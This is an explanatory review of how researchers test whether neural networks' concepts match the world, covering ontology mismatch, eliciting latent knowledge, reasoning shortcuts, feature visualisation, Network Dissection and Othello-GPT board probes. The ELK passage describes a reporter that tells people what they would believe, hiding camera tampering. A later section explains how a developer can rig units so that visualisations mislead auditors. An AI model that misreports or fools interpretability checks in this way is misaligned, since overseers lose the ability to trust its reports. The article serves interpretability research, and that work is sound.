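# Measuring how well the concepts learned by neural networks match the world

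## What a network's ontology is and what would make it a good one

A neural network's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to sort its inputs, together with the relations between those concepts. A concept here is any category or quantity that applies to many inputs, such as "dog", "north" or "force". The concepts form during training as a by-product of learning a task, without engineers writing them in, and the network represents them as long lists of numbers that people cannot read at a glance. To find out whether the concepts match anything real, researchers compare them with a reference structure, meaning facts they know independently of the network, such as the position on a game board or the streets of a city.

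### Networks, activations and features

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, the input may be the brightness of each of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, and the output may be ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Layers of units, or neurons, connect the input to the output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers the units produce for a given input are the network's activations.

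Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this process, often millions of times. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained network on a new and usually smaller task.

Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then updates these lists, and the list at one position can take in information from earlier positions. After the final layer, the model uses the list at the last position to compute a probability for every token that might come next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives most of the probability to "Paris".

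A layer with 1,000 units produces 1,000 activations for each input, and we can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point in a space with 1,000 axes. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. The pattern is often a direction in this space, and the concept is more strongly present the further the point lies along that direction. To calculate the strength, researchers multiply each activation by the matching component of the direction and add the products. For example, in a layer with two units, activations of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a strength of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. A probe is a simple predictor, usually linear, that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations.

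R² measures how well predictions of a quantity match its true values. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared distances of the true values from their average. If the true temperatures in three cities are 10, 20 and 30 degrees and a probe predicts 15, 20 and 25, the squared errors add up to 50 and the squared distances to 200, so R² is 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

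Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching components, divided by the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so even a modest value can indicate a relationship.

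### Ontology mismatch

People state instructions and goals in their own concepts. For example, "Keep the diamond safe" refers to a diamond, a place and a notion of safety. If a network uses different concepts, something has to connect those words to whatever the network represents. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call the difference in concepts ontology mismatch and the search for the connection ontology identification.

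An article on the discussion site LessWrong, *ontology identification*, considers the seemingly precise goal of making as much diamond as possible, where the amount is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's model of the world treats atoms as basic objects and gives carbon the type number 6. The programmers can then write the goal as a count of type-6 objects linked to exactly four others of type 6. Later the machine learns nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no basic object of type 6, so the goal refers to nothing. A person would say that carbon was a nucleus with six protons all along. There is no general formula for translating the goal into the new model, and doing so involves choices, such as whether carbon-14, with its two extra neutrons, still counts. The example is deliberately unrealistic, but the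 same problem could arise much sooner, as soon as a machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, brought the problem closer to trained networks. They imagine a machine that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe after a thief has taken it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues therefore imagine adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They would train it on cases easy enough for people to know the answer.

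Two very different reporters would score equally well in this training. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's concepts into human ones. If the predictor tracks what lies at each point in space, the translator finds the points that hold the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The "human simulator" works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two disagree only when the footage fools people, which is when the reporter is needed. Favouring simpler reporters may not select the direct translator, because if the predictor uses a huge and very detailed model, translating from it could be more complex than imitating a person.

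Researchers disagree about how far an AI's concepts will differ from people's. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that advanced AI will use concepts fundamentally alien to people. If that is right, Wentworth argues, even the instruction "do what I mean" fails, because the system cannot faithfully represent what people mean. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent and leans towards the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. A commenter on the essay would not be surprised to find electrons in an AI's ontology, but argues that "easy to understand" depends on how the one doing the understanding works, so an AI might have no corresponding concept. Asking the question separately for each concept seems more useful, since researchers can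 then check one at a time.

*Constituting What Counts*, which draws on Husserl and Heidegger, focuses on how to build a meeting point between a model's picture of the world and the human one, and sets aside the question of whether a model can learn the right ontology. Building that meeting point still requires finding out what the model's picture contains.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

High accuracy on a task does not show that a network has the intended concepts. For example, a network might look at one handwritten digit at a time and assign it a number, after which a fixed program adds two such numbers. Training corrects the network only when the sum is wrong, and the training set has only two kinds of example, 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2.

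The network could learn to read all three digits correctly, but it could also read 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1. The first pair then gives 1 + 0 = 1 and the second gives 1 + 1 = 2. Both sums are correct even though the network misreads every digit and has merged 0 and 2 into a single category.

The network assigns the numbers *a*, *b* and *c* to pictures of 0, 1 and 2. The training examples give only two equations for these three unknowns, *a* + *b* = 1 and *a* + *c* = 2. Since the numbers must be digits, *a* can be 0 or 1, and each choice gives one solution. A million more pictures of the same two pairs would not rule out either solution. In the wrong one, *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, so the network would add 1 and 2 and get 1. Training on 0 + 0 = 0 as well would have prevented this error by forcing *a* to be 0.

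*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys such cases, called "reasoning shortcuts", in which a network gives right answers that comply with the given rules but misreads the concepts. Networks learned such shortcuts in the experiments in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), where one task had only four digit sums, including 0 + 6, 4 + 6 and 2 + 8. The trained networks often read 0 as 5, 2 as 7, 4 as 9, 6 as 1 and 8 as 3, which gets all of those sums right. The standard version of the task contains every pair of digits, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) lists it as provably free of shortcuts. Doubles such as 3 + 3 are alone enough to determine each digit, provided the network reads the two images separately and in the same way.

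Complete data does not always help, though. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that must tell whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. The network can get every answer right while distinguishing only odd digits from even ones, so it learns two categories instead of ten. The smallest version of this task has two binary digits and asks whether they differ. Marconato and colleagues count 16 ways of reading the four possible pairs that keep every answer correct, and 15 of them are wrong. If the network has to read each digit separately by the same procedure, the only wrong reading left is the one that swaps 0 and 1.

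Researchers who have the true labels for the concepts can measure how much a network merges them. Marconato and colleagues describe a "collapse" score, which is 1 minus the share of the available categories that the network uses. The network trained on 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 uses two of three categories, so it scores one third. The score doesn't detect swaps, because a network that swaps two categories still uses both and scores zero. If every training pair has to add up to 3, as in an example from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), a network can classify 1 as 2 and 2 as 1 and still get every sum right.

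### A definition of a world model

These networks output their readings, so anyone can check them. Most networks do not, so anyone testing them has to define what counts as finding a concept in the activations. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, do this for one important case, an internal representation of the state of whatever produced the data. Their definition requires more than good performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, and it would be odd to say that the table models the game.

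Li and colleagues use a robot vacuum cleaner as their example. The world, W, is a real living room. The camera is the observation function, α, which turns the state of the world into input data. The network, *f*, turns the camera image into motor commands. They cut the network in two at some internal layer. The first part, *f*₁, maps the image to the activations at that layer, which make up a space Z, and the second part, *f*₂, maps Z to the motor commands.

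Next comes M, a simplified picture of the world, in this case the robot's position on a floor plan. A modelling function, φ, takes the real room to the correct position on the plan. A read-out, *g*, takes the activations in Z to a position on the plan. The network contains the world model M if the two routes agree for every state *w* of the room:

φ(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(α(*w*)))

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. Both φ and *g* also have to be simple, since otherwise one could pick any read-out and call its output the model, which would make the definition empty. For *g*, simple often means linear, which makes it an ordinary probe, and for φ it can mean something a person could work out and describe.

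Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude uninteresting cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute M directly from the input. This is stricter than it sounds, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain relations such as that between a country and its capital, in roughly linear form. A theorem by Floris Takens shows that for a system with *n* changing quantities, 2*n* + 1 successive measurements of just one of them are generally enough to reconstruct the full state. A network that received such a series might appear to have discovered the hidden system when the input already contained it. An "emergent" world model must not be simply readable from the output either. For example, if the task is to label the mood of a text, finding mood inside the network is no surprise.

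The model must also be causal, because the first half of a network can carry information that the second half doesn't use. To check this, researchers test whether the value of M predicts some chosen aspect of the output. They then intervene by editing the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted.

Li and colleagues apply this to a network that Alec Radford and two co-authors trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive or negative as well as the best systems of the day. The world W is the reviewers and their feelings, α is the writing and collecting of reviews, and M is the writer's sentiment. A human labeller supplies φ, and *g* just reads off that neuron. The network wrote text that people judged negative when Radford's team held the neuron at zero, and positive when they held it at one. So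 the neuron affects the output, though it is far from determining which character comes next. Later researchers questioned its role in prediction, but Li and colleagues consider their results unclear.

Whether this world model counts as learned depends on which read-outs count as simple. The read-out here uses a single number, and a single character of the input reveals almost nothing about a reviewer's mood, so the world model counts as learned. The case would be weaker if a simple read-out could also add up weighted words, because words in the input such as "awful" and "excellent" already indicate the reviewer's mood.

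*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) uses a stricter definition, reserving the term for a state that also changes over time in a way that helps predict what follows, and that reflects the consequences of actions. Li and colleagues leave actions out to keep their definition minimal. A robot that only registers where it is could meet their definition, but a robot that plans a route needs a state that meets the stricter one.

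### Separate qualities of an ontology

A network's ontology can be good in one respect and poor in another, and a test usually measures only one or two of them.

Correspondence to the world means that a learned concept matches something real. Bortolotti and colleagues require each learned concept to match a single true one, up to a reversible relabelling. By this standard, swapping 1 and 2 is harmless if later steps of the computation undo the swap. Coverage is how much of the world has a matching concept. The sentiment neuron corresponds well to the reviewer's mood but does not indicate whether the product was a kettle or a novel. Coverage can also depend on the input. Li and colleagues suspect that general-purpose systems have at best "local" world models, which work for some kinds of text and not for others.

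Concepts also need the right granularity and the right relations to one another. Odd and even are real properties of digits, but they are too coarse for addition. A network might also have a correct concept for every street in a city but be wrong about how the streets connect.

Another criterion is whether the network uses the quantities it represents. A probe may recover a quantity very accurately from activations that don't affect the output, so testing for use requires intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes.

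Stability is whether a network learns the same concepts when it is retrained from different random weights. Marconato and colleagues suggest retraining as a check when the concepts have no labels. If several networks solve the task equally well but learn different concepts, at least some of them have taken a shortcut. Learning the same concepts is weaker evidence that they avoided shortcuts, because they may all have taken the same one.

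For anyone who wants to reuse a network, the most important quality is transfer. Marconato and colleagues describe a driving network with the rule that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights follows this rule perfectly. But if the same network drives an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to cross red lights in an emergency, it will drive on in an emergency even when there are people in the road.

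## Picturing and naming what an image classifier responds to

Researchers know in advance which concepts a network that reads handwritten digits should have. A network that labels photographs is harder to check, because nobody has a list of the concepts it should use between the pixels and an answer such as "dumbbell". Researchers have instead compared its units with the concepts people apply to pictures. They either produce an image that activates a unit and ask a person to interpret it, or compare the unit's activity with image regions that people have outlined and labelled.

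Most of the classifiers in this work are convolutional networks. A unit, or channel, in such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. This produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the image the unit responds. Many of the networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Images that activate a unit

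Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation, which Dumitru Erhan and co-authors introduced in 2009, keeps the weights fixed and adjusts an image. Researchers pick a unit and start from random noise. They calculate the gradient, which lists how much the unit's activation would change for a small change in each pixel, and shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. Then they repeat the process many times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

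*x* ← *x* + η · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the unit's activation and η is the step size.

Suppose an image has two pixels with values a and b, and the activation is 3a − b. If both pixels start at 0.5, the activation is 1. The gradient is (3, −1), so a step of size 0.1 raises a to 0.8 and lowers b to 0.4, and the activation rises to 2. In a real network the gradient changes after every step, and the process may stop at a local peak.

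On its own, this procedure mostly produces fine, high-contrast noise that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, describes three kinds of constraint that make the image look more natural. Researchers can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but both methods weaken real edges as well as noise. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. Or they can use a second network, trained on photographs, to steer the image towards realistic ones. This gives the most realistic images, but a viewer can't easily tell which details come from the classifier and which from the second network.

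Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) used such images in *Inceptionism* to check whether a classifier had learned the right concepts. Their images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. If so, nothing in its training required it to separate the two, just as nothing in the sums 0 + 1 and 0 + 2 required a network to separate 0 from 2.

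The images alone do not prove this. The procedure adds whatever raises the score, so an arm could appear as extra evidence even if the network also recognises a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells without arms would show whether it needs the arm.

A single image can also suggest the wrong concept. One unit in *Feature Visualization* seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers produced several images at once, with a reward for differences among them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Other units respond to several unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars, so no single concept describes them.

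### Naming units by their overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human viewer with labelled data. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled with more than 1,000 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels.

To name a unit, "Network Dissection" runs every image through the network and records the unit's activation maps. It sets a threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions across the data set, enlarges each map to the size of its image, and keeps the pixels above the threshold as the unit's mask. For each concept, it then calculates the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the mask and the concept's labelled region, divided by the number in at least one of them. Both counts are totals over the data set.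 The unit takes the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04.

Suppose the data set has two images of 100 pixels each. (The unit marks more than 0.5 per cent of them here, to keep the numbers simple.)

| | Unit's mask | Lamp region | Mask and lamp overlap | Ceiling region | Mask and ceiling overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 | 40 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 30 | 1 |

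For "lamp", the overlaps add up to 12. The unions are 12 + 20 − 8 = 24 and 6 + 10 − 4 = 12, or 36 in total, so the IoU is 12/36, or 0.33. For "ceiling", the overlaps add up to 4 and the unions to 84, which gives 0.048. Both scores pass the cut-off, so the unit gets the name with the higher score, "lamp".

A low best score means only that the unit's strongest responses overlap poorly with every labelled region. As Bau and colleagues point out, the unit may match a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. It may also respond to part of an object, or to a pattern that has no name. The score also depends on the region's size. If the mask covers 0.5 per cent of the image area and the sky covers 10 per cent, the mask scores only 0.05 even if it lies entirely within the sky.

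A unit can score well and still get a questionable name. The method named one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Bau and colleagues asked people whether the automatic names described the image patches that most activated each unit. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, people accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names, compared with 91 per cent of names written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic names and 82 per cent of the human ones.

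Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units match concepts better than mixtures of units do. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256. This loses no information, since a later layer could undo the rotation and give the same answers. Yet the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. Two networks can therefore be equally accurate while their units match human concepts to very different degrees.

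*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method because its cut-off of 0.04 is unexplained and even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. It also argues that a match does not show what a unit does in the network. In a ResNet, a later and deeper type of classifier, up to 37 units matched "airplane". When Bau's group removed units in follow-up work, accuracy on the affected class fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one case. The small average is weak evidence that a network does not use a concept, because the remaining units may carry the same information. It does show that a unit's name alone is not enough to predict the effect of removing it.

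### How well people can predict a unit's response

If a visualisation explains a unit, people who see it should be able to predict what activates that unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier also known as Inception V1. Participants saw reference images for a unit, which were either synthetic visualisations or real photographs with extreme activations. They were then shown two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strong one.

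In the main experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with photographs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, 23 participants saw a single reference image and chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when it was synthetic and 73 per cent when it was a photograph. Experts did no better than lay people. So the synthetic images are informative, but photographs from a data set that activate the unit are more informative.

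Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with 767 units from nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to one with 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images. With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for every model, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Larger networks might have been easier because having more units leaves less need for each one to combine several concepts.

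Those scores depended on an easy choice between photographs that activate a unit very strongly and very weakly. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues also drew the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic. People had learned what the few most extreme images had in common, but this helped them much less in predicting the unit's response to other images.

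### Visualisations unrelated to normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations show almost anything. They built a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It combines an existing feather unit, an existing doughnut unit and a small classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. The method works because visualisations look different from photographs at every stage, from the initial noise to the final picture.

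Two intermediate units act as switches. With a large constant *k*, we can write the circuit as

B = max(0, D − *k*E)
C = max(0, F − *k*(1 − E))
A = B + C

Suppose *k* is 100, D is 3 and F is 5. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 5 and A equals the feather unit's activation. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0 and A equals the doughnut unit's activation. Gradient ascent on A therefore produces an image of a doughnut.

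Geirhos and colleagues applied the circuit to every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent, and in one version the units' visualisations showed the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needs no classifier, adds units that do not activate on photographs but respond to the unusually high activations that visualisation produces. In a ResNet, this made all 512 visualisations in a layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. An outside auditor therefore cannot rely on visualisations of a model whose developer may be concealing something.

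They also compared the activations that visualisations of a class caused in each layer of an unmodified Inception V1 with those caused by photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations' scores stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose clearly only in the later layers. The network therefore processes an image made to maximise the "cat" output differently from a photograph of a cat through most of its layers.

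Finally, they proved a limit on what visualisation can guarantee. Suppose someone knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, and how strongly each does so, and wants to predict the unit's activation for a new image. If the activations run from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. No method can guarantee a smaller error, because for every unit there is another with the same two extremes that behaves very differently on other images. This holds for trained neural networks in general, and even for much simpler functions.

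The proof concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82 per cent that Borowski and colleagues measured. Visualisations often help people predict the easy cases, but they cannot rule out that the network behaves differently on other images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses and then testing those with other methods.

### More natural images since 2025

Later methods have moved away from maximising the activation. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs. The resulting images are much easier to recognise. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified the class of 67 per cent of the *VITAL* images for a ResNet, compared with 13 per cent of those from MACO, an earlier method, and 69 per cent of real photographs.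 In a study, 58 participants also rated the *VITAL* images as closer to the class name or to the reference photographs.

Recognisable images are not necessarily more accurate explanations. The method copies statistics from photographs of the class, so we expect its images to resemble the class whatever the network uses to identify it. The images can still suggest problems. For "pineapple", they showed that some of the most relevant units responded to groups of fruit, which appear in many of the training photographs.

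Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why both older approaches can mislead. Maximisation finds one extreme image that may be unlike any photograph. Searching a data set for images above a threshold tends to return many that only just pass it, so a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. They propose sampling from natural images in a way that favours strong activation without a sharp cut-off:

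*q*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(β*s*(*x*))

Here *p*(*x*) is how common an image is in nature, *s*(*x*) is the activation and β controls how much the activation counts. Suppose three kinds of image make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of all photographs and have activations of 0, 1 and 2. If β is set so that each extra unit of activation multiplies an image's weight by ten, the three kinds have total weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. They then make up about 32, 32 and 36 per cent of the sample, so the rare, strongly activating images become common while the others still appear often.

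Zhou and colleagues draw such samples by steering an image generator with features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. They found these features using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Across 100 features, the human ratings averaged 2.92 for the new images and 1.92 for MACO's. The rating study did not include real photographs, which won in Borowski's experiment, so it does not settle whether the new images are better than photographs.

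### Cues that are not part of the object

Pictures of what units respond to are one way to find spurious features, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but are not part of the thing being recognised. Melanie Mitchell's essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* describes a network that classified skin lesions as benign or malignant. Malignant lesions in its training photographs had a ruler beside them more often, so the network became more likely to call a lesion malignant when the image contained a ruler. Another network told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

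Not every cue that people ignore is spurious. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters, which may identify them reliably even though people go by other features. A network that uses this texture has learned a real feature of sweaters. But a network that uses rulers to classify lesions is relying on something separate from the lesion, so it will make mistakes wherever doctors use rulers differently.

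Researchers can use TCAV to check for a suspected cue. They collect images with and without the cue, find a direction that separates the two groups in the network's activations, and measure whether a small move in that direction changes the prediction. In one such test, researchers found that a classifier associated aprons with women. The results depend on the choice of images. If basketballs are the only orange objects in the set, the direction for "basketball" may represent "orange" instead. The method may also miss cues that nobody thought of, because researchers have to suspect a cue before they can collect examples of it.

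### Removing objects to build an explicit ontology

*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) automates the search and edits the images themselves. A language model that accepts images first lists concepts it finds in a photograph, such as "beak" or "feathers". A second model outlines each one, and a third removes it and fills the gap with plausible background. The concept's score is the fall in the classifier's confidence in its original answer when it processes the edited image. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the score is 0.60. The procedure needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on models whose activations can't be accessed.

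Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, a 2025 method that reads internal activations and uses a fixed vocabulary. They removed the regions each method identified in 15,380 Broden images. In a separate test on ImageNet photographs, they measured how often each method located the labelled object.

| Classifier | Method | Average drop in confidence | Largest drop per image, on average | Objects located |
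|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | OCCAM | 47% | 94% | 68% |
| ResNet50 | CE-FAM | 44% | 84% | 74% |
| ResNet18 | OCCAM | 52% | 96% | 68% |
| ResNet18 | CE-FAM | 49% | 88% | 53% |
| ViT-B/16 | OCCAM | 50% | 96% | 66% |
| ViT-B/16 | CE-FAM | 46% | 87% | 78% |

OCCAM finds regions whose removal matters more, but it locates objects better on only one of the three classifiers. Its location scores barely vary between classifiers, probably because a separate model draws the outlines.

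OCCAM stores the results as a graph that links classes, images and concepts, and records the evidence for each link. A query can average a concept's effect over all images of a class, and a language model turns the answers into a report. According to one report, the classifier relied on "parrot", "plumage" and similar concepts for macaws, and hardly on the beak or eye. Size is a simpler explanation for part of this difference, because removing "parrot" can delete the whole bird, while removing "eye" deletes a few pixels.

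To test whether the graph helps, Russo and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as plain text, as a flat data file or as the ontology. Thirty people rated from 1 to 5 how well the resulting reports fitted a set of images. Reports based on the ontology averaged 4.70, compared with 4.55 for plain text and 4.33 for the data file. The test covered only five classes, and the ontology's lead over plain text is small.

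In another experiment on models that match images with text, Russo and colleagues corrected for region size. Removing one of the three most influential concepts cut the accuracy of one CLIP model from 69 to 23 per cent, and removing all three cut it to 7 per cent. The influential concepts for volleyball included hair in every model and smiling faces in two, though neither is part of the sport.

A classifier may rely on a concept even if removing it lowers confidence only slightly. If a ball and a net are each enough to identify volleyball, removing either one alone may change nothing. The ontology also contains only concepts that the language model can name and the second model can outline, so it could omit a cue such as the sweater texture even if the classifier depends on it.

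## Probing an Othello model for the board

In a board game, the moves so far determine what is on every square, so a short program can work out what a network should represent, which it can't do for photographs. Researchers have used Othello to test whether a network that processes only lists of moves also represents the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, which starts with two black and two white discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs change colour. If a row contains a black disc, two white discs and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square and turn both white discs black. A player must know each disc's current colour to work out the legal moves, and that colour may have changed several times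 during the game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. (Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model described earlier.) The network has eight layers, each producing 512 activations per move. Its input is a list of squares, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. Nothing in the input indicates that B4 is next to C4, or that discs change colour.

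After training, the model's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the new copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

### Reading the board from the activations

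To train a probe, researchers run games through the network, record the activations at one layer after each move, and pair them with the true board. For each square, a linear probe calculates three weighted sums of the 512 activations, one each for "black", "white" and "empty", and picks the label with the highest sum. Training changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. The probe's score is the share of squares it labels correctly in positions it wasn't trained on.

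Li and colleagues found that linear probes reached an accuracy of about 80 per cent at best, compared with 53 per cent for always answering "empty". With a nonlinear probe, a small network with one hidden layer, accuracy rose to 98.3 per cent. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board, but in a form that a linear probe can't read.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed the labels instead of the probe. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. A linear probe for these labels reached 99.6 per cent accuracy.

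A little algebra explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then *m* × *t*, where 1 means black and −1 means white. Suppose the activations contain *m* and *t*, and a linear probe calculates *am* + *bt* + *k*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for a disc to be black require

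*a* + *b* + *k* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *k* > 0

Adding these gives *k* > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

*a* − *b* + *k* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *k* < 0

which add up to *k* < 0. No linear probe can satisfy both, but a nonlinear one can multiply *m* by *t*.

"Mine" and "theirs" also suit this task better than black and white, because the same rule then covers both players. Some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, attend to only one player's moves. Black and white seem natural to a person watching the game, and Nanda and colleagues take the case as a warning against assuming that a network uses the observer's categories.

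### Editing the internal board

A probe may read information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They picked a disc, chose the colour it should have instead, and measured the probe's error *L* relative to this altered board. Then they shifted the activations *x* in small steps of size α to reduce the error:

*x* ← *x* − α · ∂*L*/∂*x*

Feature visualisation adjusts pixels in much the same way. Later layers also draw on earlier moves, which still reflect the real board, so the researchers repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

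If the network uses this board to choose moves, its predictions should now fit the altered position. Suppose that position has three legal moves, C3, D6 and F5, and the network's three most probable moves are C3, D6 and E3. This counts as two errors, the illegal E3 and the missing F5. Over 1,000 test cases, the original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could have produced the altered board, the average still fell from 2.59 to 0.06, which is hard to explain if the network had only memorised games.

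Nanda and colleagues' linear probe gives a direction for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" at each square. To change how the model represented a square, they only had to add a multiple of the chosen direction to the activations at every layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one.

Edits do not always work this well, even when a probe can read the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear probes succeed even on a single-layer Othello network, but that edits to such shallow networks can have little effect. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026), Brodjian, Hobley and Perona trained identical transformers on standard Othello and three simpler versions. In one version, discs never change colour, so every game fills the board with the same checkerboard pattern. Probes read the board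 well in all four versions, but each simplification of the rules made edits less effective.

The checkerboard network may not need a separate record of colours, because it can predict legal moves from which squares are occupied. But this does not explain the results for another version of the game, in which players may place a disc next to any disc of their own and trapped discs still change colour. Edits worked much less well there too, even though predicting moves still requires knowing the whole board.

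An edit may also fail because of the editing method. Brodjian and colleagues trained another network on a simulated world of moving discs, and edits along the probes' directions failed to move a disc to a new position. But they also trained a separate function to convert true positions into activations. When they overwrote one layer with the function's output, the network's predictions changed as intended.

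### Control tasks and comparison networks

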